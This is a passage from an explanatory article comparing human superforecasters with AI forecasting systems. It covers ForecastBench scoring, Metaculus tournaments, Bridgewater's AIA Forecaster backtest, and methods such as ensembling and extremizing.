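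This defense supports the superforecasters' general reputation more than their forecasts about AI. If one mistaken belief about language models caused all the errors, it probably also affected their other 2022 answers about AI, including the 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Readers have good reason to shift those timelines earlier, as the superforecasters have since done.

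The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. Being right about the olympiad may therefore be no reason to give more weight to a participant's forecast of extinction by 2100.

The panel's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. If superforecasters in 2022 had reasoned the same way and assumed slow progress, switching to rapid progress would have raised their forecast from 2.1% to about 11%, close to the AI experts' 12%. The 11% is an upper limit, because they surely gave rapid progress some weight already. They may also have had other reasons for doubting a catastrophe. Some panelists in 2026 expected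 smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and AI scores on mathematics tests can't confirm or refute that.

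## AI systems measured against superforecasters

Superforecasters have also become a standard for judging AI. Researchers needed one because a Brier score depends on how hard the questions are, and nobody knows the best score possible. ACE had produced a group with a record of beating other forecasters, so matching them became the usual goal for AI systems. In 2026 the best systems roughly matched them on the main test, although the superforecasters in that test had made their forecasts two years earlier.

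### How ForecastBench works

The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe it as a response to a weakness in earlier tests, which used questions about past events, so a model might have read the answers in its training text. Researchers tried to avoid this by asking only about events after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. But stated cutoffs can be wrong, later training can add newer facts, and each new generation of models, with its later cutoff, makes more questions unusable.

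ForecastBench asks only about things that haven't happened yet, so neither the training data nor a search engine can contain the answer. It works like this:

1. Every night, software collects questions from nine sources. *Market questions* come from sites where people already forecast, such as Metaculus and Polymarket. *Dataset questions* come from templates filled in with public data, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% before a certain date.
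2. A language model sorts the questions by subject and throws out bad ones.
3. Every two weeks, the software draws a new set of questions. AI teams get it 24 hours before their forecasts are due, which leaves too little time for people to answer it by hand.
4. Forecasters give one probability for each market question. For dataset questions they give up to eight, with deadlines from a week to ten years away.
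5. The software updates the scores every night as questions resolve.

Systems that enter in different months answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts each score for difficulty. For a market question, it measures difficulty by the score of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and subtracts this from the forecaster's score. Suppose the price was 70%, a forecaster said 80%, and the event happened. On ACE's scale, the market scored 0.18 and the forecaster 0.08, for an adjusted score of −0.10 (lower is better). If the event had not happened, the adjusted score would have been +0.30. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how various forecasters did on them.

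Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the result as a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √*S*). Here *S* is the forecaster's average adjusted score, counting only one outcome per question, plus the average difficulty of all questions. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always says 50% gets about 50.

### The 2024 baseline

In ForecastBench's comparison, people made forecasts only once, in July 2024. About 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters each answered some of a set of 200 questions. ForecastBench used each group's median forecast on each question. An average of 49 members of the public and eight superforecasters answered each question.

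Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, give the original scores, which are doubled here to match ACE's scale:

| Forecaster | Score in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.192 |
| Public, median | 0.242 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best AI system | 0.244 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 |

The best AI system was about as good as a crowd of ordinary people, and the superforecasters' lead over it was much too large to be luck. Even this result overstates the AI systems' own forecasting ability, because the best ones were given the market prices. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) point out in *AIA Forecaster* that the top system would have done better on market questions by repeating the price it was given.

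### The 2026 leaderboard

Superforecasters still had a clear lead in April 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that they scored 80.3 on the Brier Index on market questions, while the nearest AI system scored 75.8. These scores mean the AI system's squared error was about 50% larger.

AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. On June 29, a system from the company Cassi AI passed them on market questions for the first time. It uses several language models, and another model reviews their reasoning before the system gives a final forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published on July 16, reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall.

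That phrase doesn't mean that the systems were equally good. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15%, which leaves plenty of room for the superforecasters to be better. They also still ranked first overall in early July, with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. (Lightning Rod has systems of its own on the leaderboard.)

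*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives the most detailed results for market questions, which its pseudonymous author recalculated from the public data. The table shows the results as of August 10 and 11. The last two columns give the improvement over the market price on ACE's scale.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Improvement over the market | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system of May 2026 | 76.6 | 0.044 | 0.011 to 0.081 |
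| Superforecasters, median | 75.6 | 0.035 | 0.003 to 0.071 |

The difference between the two is much smaller than the uncertainty about either. The superforecasters' score uses only 57 market questions, because no others from their 2024 round had resolved. ForecastBench's overall score averages the market and dataset scores, so those 57 questions count as much as the 521 resolved dataset forecasts.

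Cassi's lead also has to be discounted for luck, because hundreds of systems have entered. Dominus tested 527 entries and found none that clearly beat the market price after correcting for the number of tests. He argues that Cassi deserves an exception because the institute had singled it out three weeks earlier. But the institute chose Cassi because it led the same leaderboard, so that choice doesn't remove the effect of luck. The superforecasters have a better claim to an exception, since they were the comparison group from the start.

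The AI systems look stronger on dataset questions. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that scores only those questions. Such rankings can change quickly. Four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but three had fallen below them by mid-April.

The index is useful for comparing forecasters on the same day rather than across months, because a rise in the average difficulty of all the questions lowers everyone's index. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August for this reason, although their forecasts and adjusted score did not change.

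### Could the systems see market prices?

ForecastBench gave both people and AI systems a market price with every market question. The price was ten days old by the time forecasts were due. At least some superforecasters used it, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

AI systems forecast much better when they are given the market price. The institute runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. Dominus gives their median index as 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Most systems made the forecast worse by changing it, and 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. Some systems hardly changed the price. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

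Copying market prices can't explain the top scores on the leaderboard. A system that submitted the latest market price on the due date would have scored 72.3, well below both Cassi and the superforecasters. But their scores don't measure how well either would do without a market price to start from. This matters to governments and companies because their questions usually have no market.

### People who last forecast in 2024

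Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied to the parity claim a week later with *Not So Fast*. It objects that continuously improving AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from July 2024. Those forecasters worked largely alone and under time pressure, and updated their forecasts little, while the Good Judgment Project had found that teams do better. The company normally assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question, about twice as many as ForecastBench had on average.

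These objections are fair, and the 2024 data partly support them. Alur and colleagues found that extremizing the superforecasters' median made it more accurate, with a best constant of 1.72. Forecasts from ACE's elite teams had often needed little or no extremizing. The forecasters in ForecastBench had apparently shared less of what they knew, so their answers could have produced a better forecast than the plain median.

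Other features of the comparison favor the human forecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that it compared one language model with the median of a crowd. That was a good objection to the early results, but it is weaker now that leading entries such as Cassi's combine several models.

The difficulty adjustment is another possible source of error. It assumes that beating the market is equally hard on every kind of question, but Dominus found that forecasters gain most on the market where the price is close to 50%. Correcting for the mix of questions that the superforecasters answered improved their adjusted score by only about 0.001. Nobody can make the same correction for changes in the markets themselves. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since 2024, the market is harder for a new system to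 beat than it was for the superforecasters.

The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment worries that the new comparison will just become outdated too if people again work alone and forecast only once. It would prefer an open contest in which participants can update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

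### Bridgewater's backtest

The investment firm Bridgewater built a system called the AIA Forecaster and tested it on old ForecastBench questions. Its human opponents were the same superforecasters from 2024, so the result is not a second, independent comparison. Alur and colleagues report these scores, again doubled:

| Forecaster | ForecastBench market questions (76) | All ForecastBench questions (498) | Questions from busy markets in 2025 (1,610) |
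|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.151 | 0.215 | 0.252 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.148 | 0.222 | – |
| Market price | 0.193 | – | 0.221 |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.219 | 0.244 | 0.265 |

The system tied with the superforecasters and lost to the market on the harder questions from 2025. It kept its lead over the superforecasters when the researchers extremized their median by the best possible amount, which answers the complaint that only the AI's forecasts had been extremized.

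Many of these questions are not independent of each other. The 1,610 come from 322 markets, each with forecasts on five dates. The 498 include the same question with several deadlines, since the human survey had only 200 questions. Someone who misjudged one trend could therefore miss several of them.

A bigger concern is that the system made its forecasts after the events. It searched the web with instructions to ignore anything published after the forecast date, but search engines often get dates wrong. Even a search for "Google stock price analysis" could return an article that mentions the stock's later price.

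The researchers had another language model look for such leaks, and they estimate that leaks affected about 1.65% of search results. Removing every flagged result raised the system's score by less than 0.001. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags raised it by about 0.001, compared with the system's 0.007 lead over the superforecasters. But when people checked 502 search records by hand, they found 25 leaks, nine of which the model had missed. The leaks the model caught clearly don't explain the tie, and the ones it missed could explain it only if they had a much larger effect.

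Newer models can have an advantage in backtests even when no information about the outcomes leaks. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, says that a model trained closer to the test dates has more information about the news of that period and can run more relevant searches. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that tests of whether AI matches superforecasters have not yet been rigorous enough to rule out leaks or luck.

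The AIA Forecaster also made live predictions in August 2025. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.200 and the market price scored 0.222. The outcomes could not have leaked because they were not yet known, but 64 questions are too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate, and no superforecasters took part.

### Metaculus's professionals

Metaculus runs the best direct contest between people and AI, because both answer the same new questions during the same months. For the human side, Metaculus hires ten "Pro Forecasters", who are experienced and very good but are not the same group as Good Judgment's superforecasters. Metaculus hides their forecasts so that the AI bots can't copy them.

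Each side's forecast combines ten forecasters, usually by taking the median. The bots on the team are the ones that did best on a separate set of questions. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros were more accurate. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the first five results:

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
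| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported in December that the gap had narrowed to −0.26 that summer. The Pros won both 2026 tournaments by margins that luck could easily explain. In July 2026, Good Judgment claimed that the Pros had won every time "by a large margin", which was true of most of the earlier tournaments but not of the spring one.

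The best individual forecasters were still human. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot over 99 questions, and in the summer four Pros did. The best single bot did worse against the Pro team than a team of bots did, so the bots' near-tie in the spring depended on pooling their forecasts, much as the Good Judgment Project's success did.

In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the contest had hundreds of entrants. Its questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Entrants earned the most points by being close to the truth for longest, so the cup rewards steady updating, which is easy for a bot.

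The people in the cup had chosen to enter and were not a selected team of superforecasters. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition results. But he thinks AI systems are now close to skilled human forecasters, which he did not think a year earlier.

The Financial Times compared Good Judgment's own superforecasters with an AI system and the market on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, while the superforecasters have consistently beaten it. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, and the market's estimate was in the low 90s. But an estimate of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.013, where 0 is perfect, so the superforecasters gained almost nothing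 by being certain on that decision. The Federal Reserve's committee also has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test was very small, and the AI's results came from a backtest.

### What ACE's methods add to AI

Many of these systems work like a small Good Judgment Project. The AIA Forecaster starts ten copies of a model, which search the news and forecast independently. A "supervisor" model looks for disagreements among them and searches for facts that would settle them. The system then extremizes the result. Alur and colleagues measured the steps separately on the 498 ForecastBench questions:

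| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model search the news as it sees fit | 0.246 | 0.228 |
| Average ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.236 | 0.228 |
| Add the supervisor | 0.228 | 0.225 |
| Extremize | 0.225 | 0.215 |

The first two rows overlap, so the gains can't be added up. The last gain is between 4% and 6%. Its exact size is unclear because the researchers compare extremizing with the plain average of 0.228, not with the supervisor's score.

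Searching matters far more on questions about current events. In the live test of 64 markets, the system scored 0.72 without a search engine, which is worse than forecasting 50% on every question.

The supervisor helped only when it could look things up. A model that read the ten forecasts and wrote its own without doing any research scored 0.234, worse than their plain average, because it gave outliers too much weight. The successful version overrides the average only when its confidence is high after new research. This fits one explanation of ACE's teams, that discussion helps most when it brings in new information.

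Extremizing helps AI systems for a partly different reason than it helped ACE's crowds, whose members had often read different things. Ten copies of one model have nearly the same information, but each gives forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would be right. The researchers suspect that this comes from the training in which people rate a model's answers. Telling the models to hedge less was largely ineffective, but extremizing their forecasts with a fixed constant of about 1.73 worked well. That constant is slightly below those that had worked best on ACE's first season.

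Other ACE methods appear in developers' instructions to their models. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus asks how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and for one way the answer could turn out to be no and one way it could be yes. It also tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. These instructions resemble ACE's probability training. FutureSearch ranks the ten parts of the CHAMPS KNOW course by how prominent they are in AI forecasts. Neither the prompt nor the ranking tests whether the advice makes a model more accurate, so the evidence for such prompts is much weaker than the evidence for averaging and extremizing.

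Choosing the best forecasters also improves the forecasts of bot teams. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found little difference among teams of two to ten top bots, but adding weaker ones made the forecasts worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. A plain median of all the forecasts is evidently a poor method when most of the forecasters are bad, as Budescu and Chen had found with people.

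A system can also learn from resolved questions in a way that people can't. Its developers can give it only the news from before an event, check its forecast, change something and try again as often as they like. Some researchers also retrain the model, rewarding it for accurate probabilities. Lee and colleagues report that this has improved forecasts, but they describe several difficulties, including that a single outcome is a noisy signal of a forecast's quality, and that models have already been trained on the outcomes of most past events, which leaves few questions to learn from.

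It is hard to say how much of the recent progress comes from these methods and how much from better language models. Metaculus enters bots that use new models with a simple, nearly unchanged prompt. One of them came first in early 2025, but none made the top ten in the spring of 2026, which suggests that the additional methods now matter. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, based on responses from 39 developers, reached the same conclusion. These methods don't have to be expensive, though. Jeffrey Liang, who built the bot that won the cup, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

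### Forecasting with AI's help

Combining people's forecasts with an AI's can improve accuracy even when the AI is less accurate. Alur and colleagues found that the best mixture of the market price and their system's forecast on the 1,610 questions from busy markets gave two-thirds of the weight to the price and one-third to the AI. The mixture scored 0.212 (lower is better), compared with 0.221 for the market alone and 0.252 for the AI alone, so the AI's forecasts must have contained information that the market price didn't reflect. Adding statistical models to ordinary forecasters had a similar benefit in IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition.

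That gain comes from averaging, and it doesn't show that a person who reads an AI's forecast will use it well. The person may trust the forecast too much to add anything to it, or may ignore it. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's system as another professional who helps him improve his predictions. De Neufville says that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board.

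Top forecasters already use AI for research, so a new human baseline will be hard to interpret. If superforecasters are allowed to use AI, their scores no longer reflect human judgment alone, but a ban would take away a tool they would normally have.

Many customers may choose between superforecasters and AI on price before considering accuracy. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Good Judgment says it uses AI throughout its work but always keeps people involved. It also says that language models have not matched its superforecasters in its own small sample of client questions. It finds that AI systems write bad forecasting questions, which use unclear terms or rely on data that don't exist.

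AI systems may also be weaker on conditional questions, the "contingent" forecasts in ACE's name. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what they were being asked. The researchers the blog's author spoke to thought that AI had improved since then but was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were working on a new test.
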